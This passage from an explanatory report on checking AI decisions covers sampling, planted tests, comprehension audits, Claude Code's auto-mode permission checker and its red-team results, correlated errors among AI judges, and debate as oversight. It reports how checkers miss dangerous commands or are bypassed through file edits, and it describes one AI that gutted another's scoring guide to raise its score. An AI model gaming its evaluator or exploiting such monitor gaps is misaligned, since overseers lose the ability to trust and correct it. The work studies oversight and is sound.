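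That figure can't be applied to the whole collection, because the researchers checked every record the model kept but only a tenth of those it rejected. They found one wrongly rejected record in that tenth, which suggests about ten among all the rejects. The model kept 114 records that belonged in the review, so recall was probably closer to 92%, and the sample doesn't rule out a figure as low as about 72%. The review still did much better than one that checks no rejects, though it required checking 207 more records.

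Comparing several filters cannot replace checking a random sample. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), researchers obtained the full text of a record only if at least one of four screening methods had kept it. All four excluded 209 of the 1,131 records. A later run with another model picked out 13 of those, and the researchers decided on a second look that two should have been read in full. Because the later model chose the 13, they reveal little about the other 196, which might include papers that all five methods missed for the same reason.

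### Choosing where to look

If the employer suspects where its filter goes wrong, recruiters can look there more often. Suppose 5,000 of the rejected applications scored just below the cut-off and 500 of them are good, while the other 44,600 contain the remaining 200 good ones. Here is what recruiters could expect from two ways of reading 300:

| Sample | Read near the cut-off | Good ones found there | Read elsewhere | Good ones found there |
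|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 30 | 3 | 270 | about 1 |
| Weighted towards the cut-off | 200 | 20 | 100 | 0 or 1 |

Recruiters find about five times as many good applicants with the weighted sample, and the employer can still estimate the total by adjusting for how many applications they read in each group. They read one in 25 applications near the cut-off and one in 446 elsewhere, so each good application they find counts as 25 if it was near the cut-off and 446 if it was not.

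However, the employer learns less about the rest of the pile this way. If all 100 applications checked from the rest are poor, that group could still contain more than 1,300 good ones. If the employer had checked 270 and all were poor, it could contain at most about 500.

The weighting also relies on scores from the filter the employer is trying to check. If the filter scores people returning from career breaks much too low, they will land far below the cut-off, where recruiters now check few applications. Risk scores can therefore help find more mistakes, but they can't provide a stronger guarantee unless people assume the scores are roughly right.

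Stratified sampling is a more cautious approach. Recruiters divide the pile into groups and take a fixed share or number from each, regardless of which groups look risky. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* used this method when two researchers checked the model's rejects, grouping the records by the reason the model gave for rejecting them. If 600 of the employer's rejects have career breaks, a simple random sample of 300 will include only about four of them. Taking 50 from that group gives a usable answer about it, but somebody first has to realise that career breaks might matter.

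### Where random samples fail

A random sample is good for measuring how often common errors occur, but it may easily miss a rare, severe one. If ten of a million verdicts would cause severe harm, 3,000 random checks have about a 3% chance of including any of them. Finding one would not stop the other nine, which may already have taken effect. An organisation worried about such cases needs to check every item of the kind that could cause them, such as every payment above a certain amount, or prevent the system from acting on those items by itself.

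A sample also describes only the version of the system that produced it. Suppose the employer checks 100 rejects a week and finds nothing wrong for a year. The rule of three gives a limit of about 0.06% for the whole year. But if the supplier updated the filter last week, only 100 of those checks apply to the new version, and its limit is 3%. If 1% of the new version's rejects are good, there is a 37% chance that a week's sample contains none of them.

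The arithmetic also holds only if nobody can influence which items get checked. A dishonest supplier that knew auditors drew their sample on the first Monday of the month could run a better filter on those days. Keeping the schedule secret prevents this, but it doesn't help much against someone who needs to succeed only once. If checkers look at 3,000 items in a million, a single malicious item has a 99.7% chance of going unchecked.

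A large penalty can partly make up for a low chance of being caught. Someone with a 0.3% chance of being caught may still behave if the penalty is more than about 330 times what they stand to gain. But not everyone calculates this way. Innovation Growth Lab summarises a field experiment in which Nagin and colleagues (2002) varied how often an employer monitored its staff. Many employees shirked more when they were monitored less, but a substantial proportion didn't react. Whether they reacted was related to how well they thought the employer treated them in general.

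### Planted tests

When real errors are too rare to learn from, an organisation can add some of its own. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a bomb or weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag and records whether the screener reports it. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2010), an early version of an economics article, gives three more examples. The US Transportation Security Administration has had people smuggle weapons through checkpoints. Police investigators dropped wallets with marked money near officers to see whether they handed them in. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, mixed images of known quality into the work.

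Planted tests (known errors slipped into the stream) directly measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the employer has its recruiters check 7,200 of the system's verdicts and adds 50 more that it knows are wrong. The recruiters catch 40 of the 50, or 80%, with a margin of error from 66% to 90%. If they also catch 115 real errors, the 7,200 verdicts probably contained about 144 (115 / 0.8), of which the recruiters missed about 29.

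This estimate works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If recruiters caught 80% of the planted errors but only 40% of the real ones, there were about 290 real errors and they missed more than 170. The test results would not reveal this difference. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests, for instance if the fake applications all have the same layout.

The employer can test the filter in a similar way by submitting applications that it knows are good. If the filter forwards all 59, the rule of three puts its rate of wrongful rejection below about 5%, so its recall is at least about 95%. Reaching the same conclusion from the discarded pile took 38,000 clean checks. However, the 59 must be a random sample of all good applicants, and an employer that could draw such a sample would have little need for the test. In practice, it would use invented applications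 or those of past employees, which probably resemble the applications the filter already accepts.

Planted tests show little about unfamiliar errors, because somebody has to think of an error before planting it. They may even give false reassurance. The game players missed the rarest illegal items, and screeners who are often tested with familiar weapons could likewise stay good at finding those without getting better at spotting an object they have never seen.

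### Giving the checker a reason to look

Planted tests can also motivate reviewers. In Rahman's example, a restaurant owner named Ann has no time to count the till, so she hires Bob to count it each night and report whether it matches the bills. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, Bob can report one without counting. If she pays the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count either.

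In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on the others only if he reports none. He must count the money to know which answer will earn his wage. Rahman (2012) works out exactly when this kind of contract can give monitors the right incentives, even if checking takes effort and only they know what they saw.

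How well this works depends on the size of the payments. Suppose Ann takes money on one night in ten and Bob values the effort of counting at $5. If she pays him $20 for every correct answer, he can say "no mismatch" every night without counting. Compared with counting, he loses an average of $2 a night in payments but saves $5 of effort.

In Rahman's formal version, a correct answer pays more when it is rarely the right one. With these numbers, Bob earns about $5.56 for a correct "no mismatch" and $50 for a correct "mismatch". If he always says "no mismatch", he averages $5. If he counts, he averages $10 minus $5 of effort, which is also $5, so a slightly higher payment makes counting worthwhile. If Ann runs the test on only one night in a hundred, the payment for catching it rises to about $500. Rahman acknowledges that very rare tests need very large payments, and that real employers may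 be limited in what they can pay.

The scheme also fails if someone tells Bob when the tests are. In another of Rahman's examples, a monitor checks whether a worker is working, and the owner sometimes secretly tells the worker not to work. If the worker tells the monitor when this happens, neither has to make any effort.

The contract causes another problem when people check an AI system, because it can penalise correct reports. If a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage for reporting the mismatch. This matters less in Rahman's formal model, where the contract also gives the worker a reason to behave, so there should be few genuine offences to report. But an AI filter will keep making real mistakes, and the review is meant to find them. The employer would have to investigate each reported error and pay reviewers for finding genuine errors as well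 as planted ones.

The theory is about effort, and it assumes that a monitor who makes the effort can tell what happened. A recruiter can read an application carefully and still misjudge it, but effort does matter. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

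### Questioning the people responsible

In the same paper, published in October 2026, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose testing whether people understand the work they approve. They focus on companies that use AI to build more advanced AI, where AI now writes most of the code. An auditor would pick a piece of research or engineering, such as a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it. The work may include hundreds of code changes, and whoever directed it and accepted the results would have to answer for all of it, however much the AI did.

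The audit resembles a thesis defence. The auditors prepare without telling the team, then give short notice of a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. The team may use software to find and display its work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to explain it. The standard differs by subject:

- For the design, the behaviour of the code and the process the team followed, the team needs a thorough understanding.
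- For the main findings and the analysis of results, good familiarity is enough.
- For the inner workings of the AI model, nobody has to know more than the field as a whole does.

If the team fails, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work, including for internal use, until the team fixes the problem. A team that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. The proposal rules out disciplining individuals, partly to give them less reason to bluff. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

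Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented case in which a team has built a tool that tests versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. The team leader explains the design well and says that the tool leaves out any test run that stops early. When a colleague is asked to show where it does so, he or she finds that the tool instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the other runs. An unfinished run could therefore have won, and nobody knows whether one has. The team fails, although a person had reviewed every change to the code. A planted test might not have revealed the mistake, because someone would have had to think of it first.

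A pass shows that people understand their work, but the work may still be wrong. In a second invented case, an engineer wrongly dismisses a strange result. He can explain what he did and admits under questioning that he can't justify the dismissal. His team passes, with recommendations to improve its methods.

The proposal would also suit the employer in the invented example. Its recruitment team ranked applicants with an AI-written rubric that nobody had read, and the director would have struggled to explain why the rubric included the seventh item.

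Bodkin and colleagues want auditors to choose some cases at random and others because of warning signs, and to report the two kinds separately. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, nine random audits have a 90% chance of catching at least one of them. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 45 audits. The calculation assumes that failures are independent. Catching one failing project also doesn't identify the others.

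Falling review activity is one possible warning sign. Bodkin and colleagues measured it in public code from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024 with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted changes that developers merged into a project, and inline comments by people other than the author:

| Type of change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
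|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | about 78% | 79% | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| AI use detected | – | 71% | – | 1.4 |
| From 42 very high-volume accounts | about 50% | 20% | about 1.8 | 0.8 |

People continued to review about the same share of ordinary changes, but they commented less than half as often per line. Excluding the high-volume accounts, the monthly figures imply that reviewers wrote about twice as many comments in June 2026 as in early 2024, on nearly five times as many lines of reviewed code. The number of active projects also more than doubled, so the figures don't show how hard any one reviewer was working.

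Some of the other differences are less clear than they look. The gap between changes with and without AI disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of changes. In projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of the changes from high-volume accounts in June 2026, so most of the apparent collapse in human review comes from newer projects. The group with no detected AI use must also include some AI-written code, because many tools leave no trace. Comments are also an imperfect sign of understanding, since a reviewer may understand a change and have nothing to say about it.

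Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months, which would take two auditors roughly 1,000 hours in total and the company's staff 150 hours. The company would not have to stop any work if a team failed. Bodkin and colleagues accept that a pilot that finds no gaps can't show whether the staff understand their work or the auditors asked the wrong questions. Even if the auditors asked the right questions, 22 clean audits would not rule out a failure rate of up to about 13%.

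## Does an AI checker catch more than a person?

An organisation can give AI checkers and people the same planted errors and compare the results. The AI company Anthropic did this with Claude Code, its software-writing agent, which works through a task in many steps and runs commands on the user's computer. Some commands only list the files in a folder, but others could wipe a company's database. Users originally had to approve commands before Claude Code ran them. In "auto mode", an AI checker decides instead, and it blocks commands that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at systems outside the user's own.

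### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 professional testers recruited and paid by a research vendor. They did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. The AI checker then judged the same commands.

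The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and the checker blocked 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked 6 that the checker allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
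| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the checker could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than the checker alone. If both had to object, they would have stopped 13.0%. An employer that requires a person to confirm every block before it takes effect could therefore lose most of the checker's benefit, at least if that person is no more attentive than these testers were.

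People caught 15% of the commands the checker blocked but only 5% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognise. The numbers are small, though, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few dozen, the 116 misses could have come from three or four of them.

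Early in a session, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the checker's rate stayed level. This is stronger evidence of a decline over a session than the heart-sound experiment, but it doesn't show the cause. The testers may have got tired, or they may have come to expect harmless prompts after seeing 50 of them. Those who had already answered 50 prompts when the dangerous one appeared may also have been the people who clicked fastest.

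Anthropic was testing its own product, and announced in the same article that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscribers. The testers were working in a practice environment, not on their own projects, so they lost nothing by approving the deletion of files and might have read the same prompt more carefully at work. The test used only one kind of error, a command whose danger was plain from its text. It doesn't show how well a person or an AI checker would catch an action that is harmful only because of something the user said an hour earlier.

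Even so, the gap of 75 percentage points is large enough that these limits seem unlikely to reverse the result for people who click through prompts. The 0.6-point gain is much less certain because it reflects reviewers who missed nearly everything. A person who caught 80% of what the checker missed would raise the total caught to about 98%.

### How often does the checker block something harmless?

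A checker that blocked every command would score 100% on this test, so the 89% means little without the rate of false blocks. Anthropic's August article doesn't give that rate for either the checker or the testers in the experiment.

An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, does give one for a previous version, which worked in two stages. A fast first stage gave a yes-or-no verdict and leaned towards blocking. If it flagged a command, a slower second stage reasoned about the command before deciding. Anthropic ran both stages on 10,000 real actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

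| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would catch about nine of them and block 850 harmless ones. Both stages together would catch about eight and block 40 harmless ones. Five in six blocks would still be mistaken, but a developer could tolerate 40 interruptions in 10,000 actions and probably not 850.

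The 17% rests on 52 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It may also be too low, because this test of the checker has the same selective labels problem. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so actions that nobody noticed are missing.

Anthropic found that in most misses, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks the agent to clean up a piece of work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of the system, focused on requests like this, where the user's aim is clear but the permitted scope is not. It found a significantly higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, partly because some of the agent's file edits bypassed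 the checker. Anthropic's design does not check edits inside the user's project, since the user can review and reverse them later.

A false block does little harm here. The agent receives the reason and usually finds a safer way to do the same thing, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session the tool goes back to asking the user. A job applicant whom an AI checker wrongly rejects can't immediately try another way. The invented employer would therefore need a much lower rate of false blocks, or would have to use the checker only to save applications from rejection and never to reject them.

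### Evidence from real sessions and from attacks

Anthropic also used an AI model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions in which people approved the commands, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison avoids the artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may do different work. The figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in one mode, the percentages will differ even when the rate of harm is the same. An AI model graded the harm, and Anthropic doesn't report that model's mistakes.

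Two outside firms tested the system by attacking it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found that the checker missed 12% of attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The checker also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack the agent through material it reads, and no attempt succeeded in auto mode. But fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded against the same models without the checker, so nearly all of that resistance came from the models themselves.

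### Why people reject plans but not prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts about a single command but reject 39% of plans for a whole task.

Like any override rate, these figures don't show how well people check. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if only one in 1,000 were dangerous, and people may reject a plan just because they wanted something else. Still, someone who rejects a plan has probably read it and formed an opinion. The same users are evidently willing to reject the AI's proposals, so general deference to it doesn't explain the approvals very well. A more likely explanation is that a plan concerns the user's own goals and arrives once, whereas the prompts concern details and arrive dozens or hundreds of times a day.

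Many users have also stopped reviewing commands. Nearly half of those who use the text-based version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. Without an AI checker, nothing would check those commands. In its earlier article, Anthropic describes auto mode as a clear improvement for people who skip the prompts but arguably worse for anyone who reads each one carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

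### Do a person and an AI decide better together?

The permission study compared a person working alone with an AI checker working alone, but in most workplaces the person sees the AI's verdict before deciding. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

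Hedges' g allows comparison between studies that used different scales by dividing each difference in average performance by the spread of individual results. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95% range from −0.39 to −0.07).

Combining people and AI gave better results than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

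Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The last column below adds a calculation of how often the person, the AI or both would be right if their errors were unrelated.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

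With the birds, people got most of the possible gain. With the reviews, they could have gained plenty, but they overruled the AI too often when it was right or too rarely when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI. This fits Bainbridge's warning about asking people to check a machine that does the job better than they do.

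More than 95% of the systems in the analysis gave the person the final decision, so it provides little evidence about other arrangements. If either party can block a command, as in the calculation above, adding a person can't reduce the number of dangerous commands stopped, though it can add false blocks. If the person can also overrule the AI's blocks, the combination can be worse than the AI alone.

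The experiments are old by the standards of AI, and the average loss may have been shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger follow-up, found the loss again. It pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI and almost none in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

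Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. For the other 91%, we can't tell whether the person improved on the AI's performance or made it worse. An organisation that reports only that its reviewers do better with AI has the same gap in its evidence.

Combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of the task. The analysis can't show that dividing the work caused this, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. The finding does fit the earlier results, in which the person and the AI usually each made the whole decision and the person then had to choose between the two answers.

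Both analyses measure average performance, but oversight is sometimes meant to prevent rare disasters. An airline might accept slightly worse decisions on ordinary days if a human reviewer prevented one disaster in ten years. Experiments with a few hundred ordinary cases can't detect that benefit. But the reviewer would have to spot the danger after years of approving sound decisions, and the research on rare targets gives little reason to expect this.

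### Models that prefer their own writing

If people add so little, an organisation might have a second AI check the first. But an AI may judge its own work too leniently. Hiring is a good place to test this, because applicants use language models to write their applications and employers use them to read those applications.

In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025), the researchers had several models write their own versions of 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. When the models compared versions of the same résumé, most tended to choose their own over the human one, even after the researchers controlled for text quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

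Models favoured their own résumés much less consistently when the alternative was written by another model. DeepSeek-V3 clearly preferred its own versions, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had no consistent preference for theirs. Xu and colleagues also tried telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, and adding the votes of smaller models that are worse at recognising their own writing. These remedies cut the bias against human-written résumés by 17% to 63%.

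Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) found in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* that using a checker from a different company solves only part of the problem for an employer. They had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, then had nine of those models score the letters from 1 to 10. The facts about each candidate stayed the same across letters, so only the writing differed.

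The evaluators largely agreed on which models wrote the best letters. When they saw only the letter, the highest-rated writer scored 0.45 points above an evaluator's average, and the lowest-rated, a small model that runs on a laptop, scored 0.53 below. Some models also favoured their own letters, but the shared preferences appeared whichever model was judging. Pagan and colleagues attribute both patterns mostly to style, such as how readable a letter is and how closely it echoes the advertisement.

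The effect was much smaller when the evaluators also saw the CV, with the top writer's advantage falling to 0.12 points. In the worst pairing, where weaker candidates had the favoured writer and stronger candidates a disfavoured one, about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates lost their place as a result. The shortlisting gap that Xu and colleagues found looks larger, but they compared AI writing with human writing, while Pagan and colleagues compared one AI's writing with another's, so both results could be true of the same employer.

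For anyone planning a second check, the models' shared preferences matter more than self-preference. A checker from another company will probably favour the same letters as the first, even though it won't recognise the letter as its own.

Irrelevant claims can also sway several models. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built sets of papers, products and job applicants in which one option was slightly better than the rest. They added a cue to a worse option, such as a made-up recommendation from a chief executive. Models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek often picked the worse option, even though they could identify the best one. An applicant who exaggerates in the right way might therefore get past every checker in a series.

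### Why checkers make the same mistakes

Checkers have correlated errors if they are wrong about the same items more often than chance would produce. Measuring this takes some care, because two accurate checkers agree most of the time simply by both being right. One standard measure therefore subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

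Suppose two checkers are each right about 90% of items. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right about 81% and both wrong about 1%, so they should agree on 82%. If they agree on 90% instead, both are wrong about 5% of items, and k = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. k is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the checkers are wrong about exactly the same items.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure for language models. Their version also accounts for each model's confidence and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They then had nine models judge other models' answers to difficult questions without access to the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accurate models resemble each other, which explains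 part of this correlation, but the link remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge, a Qwen model, rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a more accurate model from another company 67% correct.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random. If a model gives a wrong answer that its judge would also give, the judge marks it as correct. A judge that gets the question wrong can also mark down a right answer. As a result, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

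Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, and Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. As models improve, their remaining mistakes are harder for people to find, and these results suggest that other models also become less likely to find them.

Kim and colleagues simulated how this might affect job applicants. In the simulation, each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of these applicants may have been a poor fit, as in the pymetrics data. Even so, using different vendors protects applicants less than the earlier comparison of shared and independent filters might suggest.

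Today's models are far more capable than those in either study. If the trend has continued, their errors overlap more than these figures show, but that is an extrapolation. Two papers from September 2026 offer similar evidence on narrower tasks. *Monocultural Biases* found that post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds, may make different models' hiring decisions and biases more alike, particularly their biases about age. It concludes that testing each model separately is not enough.

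*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared general language models with a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge. The two kinds agreed with each other more than they agreed with human raters, and using one to back up the other brought only small gains. Language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the cheaper judges. The paper doesn't establish why. Shared training could be the cause, but the human raters may also have followed unwritten conventions or disagreed among themselves. A person's label is sometimes the problem when every AI judge disagrees with it.

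### What a second and a third checker add

Suppose each of three AI checkers misses 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same error in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose that the checkers share a blind spot that covers 5% of all errors, and none of them ever catches an error in it. Each checker still misses 10% overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the errors outside the blind spot. All three together miss

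0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%.

| Number of checkers | Errors all miss, if unrelated | Errors all miss, with the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | almost none | 5.0% |

Three checkers would miss 50 out of 1,000 errors instead of 1. The second checker is well worth having because it nearly halves the misses, but the third adds very little and the next seven add nothing noticeable. Each checker misses 10% of errors on its own in both columns, so testing them one at a time would never reveal the difference.

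The invented employer could run into this if it had an AI checker reread the 49,600 rejected applications, which is cheap enough to do every month. If the filter scores applicants with career breaks too low because of something it learned in training, a checker with similar training may do the same. Its agreement would then make the filter's rejections of these applicants look more reliable than they are.

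In experiments with groups of AI judges, adding more judges also stops helping after a point. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, drew juries from a pool of ten models to rate summaries and answers to questions. For each text, their system predicted which models were most likely to agree with human experts and averaged those models' scores. These juries matched the experts better than any single model did. Performance peaked at roughly five to eight members, then declined slightly. Shared errors may partly explain the decline, but larger juries also contain weaker judges because the system picks the most reliable ones first.

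An organisation can test for a shared blind spot by giving both checkers the same planted errors and counting how many get past both. If each misses 10% of 200 planted errors, about two should get past both by chance. With the blind spot described above, about ten or eleven would. But if a language model generates the planted errors, the test may leave out the errors that models tend to miss.

Adding a checker of a different kind probably helps more. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes systems in which one AI rewrote another's instructions to improve its score. In an early version, the second AI was a judge of code quality, and the first replaced the judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then produced no usable ratings, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer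 to the average human rating than the judge's real scores had been, and the system adopted the change.

Wahi's remedy is to let simple mechanical rules overrule the AI judge's approval, but never the other way round. A rule that requires every answer to contain a rating would have stopped the placeholder, however much it improved the score. The evidence is one engineer's report on his own systems, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so it doesn't show how well the remedy works elsewhere. Mechanical rules also cover only what somebody can specify. The employer could use one to confirm that a nurse has a licence, but not to decide how much a career break should count.

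A person who knows the job can make that second kind of judgement and hasn't been trained the way the models have. Three AI checkers that share a blind spot leave about 50 of 1,000 errors uncaught. A recruiter who catches 80% of those would leave ten. One who catches 5%, as the testers did with the commands that Anthropic's checker missed, would leave 47 or 48.

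## Can AI reduce a check to a size a person can handle?

A recruiter might catch most of the errors that AI checkers miss, or hardly any, and the difference may depend on the task the employer sets. The employer usually hands over a whole application and asks for a verdict. It could instead use AI to find the point on which the verdict depends, and ask the recruiter only about that.

Researchers have proposed three main ways to make a check small enough for a person. In critique, an AI points to suspected errors in another system's output and a person decides whether they are real. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person judges the point they disagree on. In nested oversight, each AI system supervises a slightly stronger one, and people supervise only the weakest.

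### Pointing out the errors

OpenAI tested critique on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Other programmers then reviewed the code, typically taking about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, reviewed it too and caught substantially more of the bugs. Raters who didn't know who had written each review preferred CriticGPT's more than 80% of the time.

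CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and its longer critiques listed more real bugs but also more imaginary ones. Programmers who started from its comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone but reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own. The programmers therefore seem to have helped mainly by removing false alarms, and to have found few bugs that CriticGPT had missed.

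A critique can make checking easier, because it is easier to decide whether one suspected error is real than whether anything is wrong, but it only helps with errors that the critic mentions. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique is easier still. A person could then work at whichever level they can manage, but would depend on the critiques at every lower level having raised the right problem.

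In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker AI judges decided whether stronger AIs had correctly solved programming problems and visual puzzles. In three of five pairings of judge and solver, the judge accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, when it heard an independent critic as well as the solver's defence. The critic had no clear effect in the other two pairings.

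In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong. The judges also checked less when they had a critique to read. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers examined, one judge had worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. If recruiters react the same way, a poor critic could make them less careful. An employer can test its critic with known errors, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) argues that this requires examples in which experts have confirmed that an error exists and what it is.

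### Arguing down to one fact

In a debate, the critic has an opponent. Suppose the invented employer advertises for a payroll manager, and its AI system shortlists eight of the 1,000 applicants. The advertisement requires an accounting qualification and says the employer will rank qualified applicants by years of payroll experience. The eighth person on the shortlist has six years.

One AI defends the shortlist by claiming that nobody outside it has both the qualification and more than six years of experience. A recruiter would need about 83 hours to check this claim by reading every application.

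A second AI tries to refute the claim, which takes only one counterexample. It cites applicant 412 as having the qualification and seven years of experience. The first AI doesn't dispute the qualification but counts only five years, because it classed a two-year hospital job as general accounting. The second AI replies that page two of the CV describes that job as running the monthly payroll for 340 staff.

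The AIs now disagree only about what page two says. The recruiter opens it, finds the line and rules for the challenger. Reading that one line lets the recruiter correct the ranking of 1,000 people by giving applicant 412 the eighth place.

The recruiter would learn less from a win for the defender. If the line isn't there, this objection has failed, but the shortlist may still be wrong. The shortlist deserves trust only if the challenger would have found any better objection that existed. A corrected shortlist is a new claim, so the challenger should get a chance to attack it too.

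The recruiter saves time because the debaters do the searching. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little a judge has to read in an idealised version. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a computation with s steps, the judge reads at most about

log₂(s) + 3 bits.

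The first term identifies the disputed step for the judge, and the other three bits are that step's result and its two inputs. A computation of a million steps takes about 23 bits, and one of two million takes 24.

The proof assumes debaters of unlimited ability and a judge who never misreads a step. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a form of debate designed for this problem, though the support for it is also theoretical.

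### When nothing in the file settles the dispute

The theory works only if there is a right answer. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), the usual assumption is that people's true preferences determine an answer that is hard for them to compute but easy for an AI.

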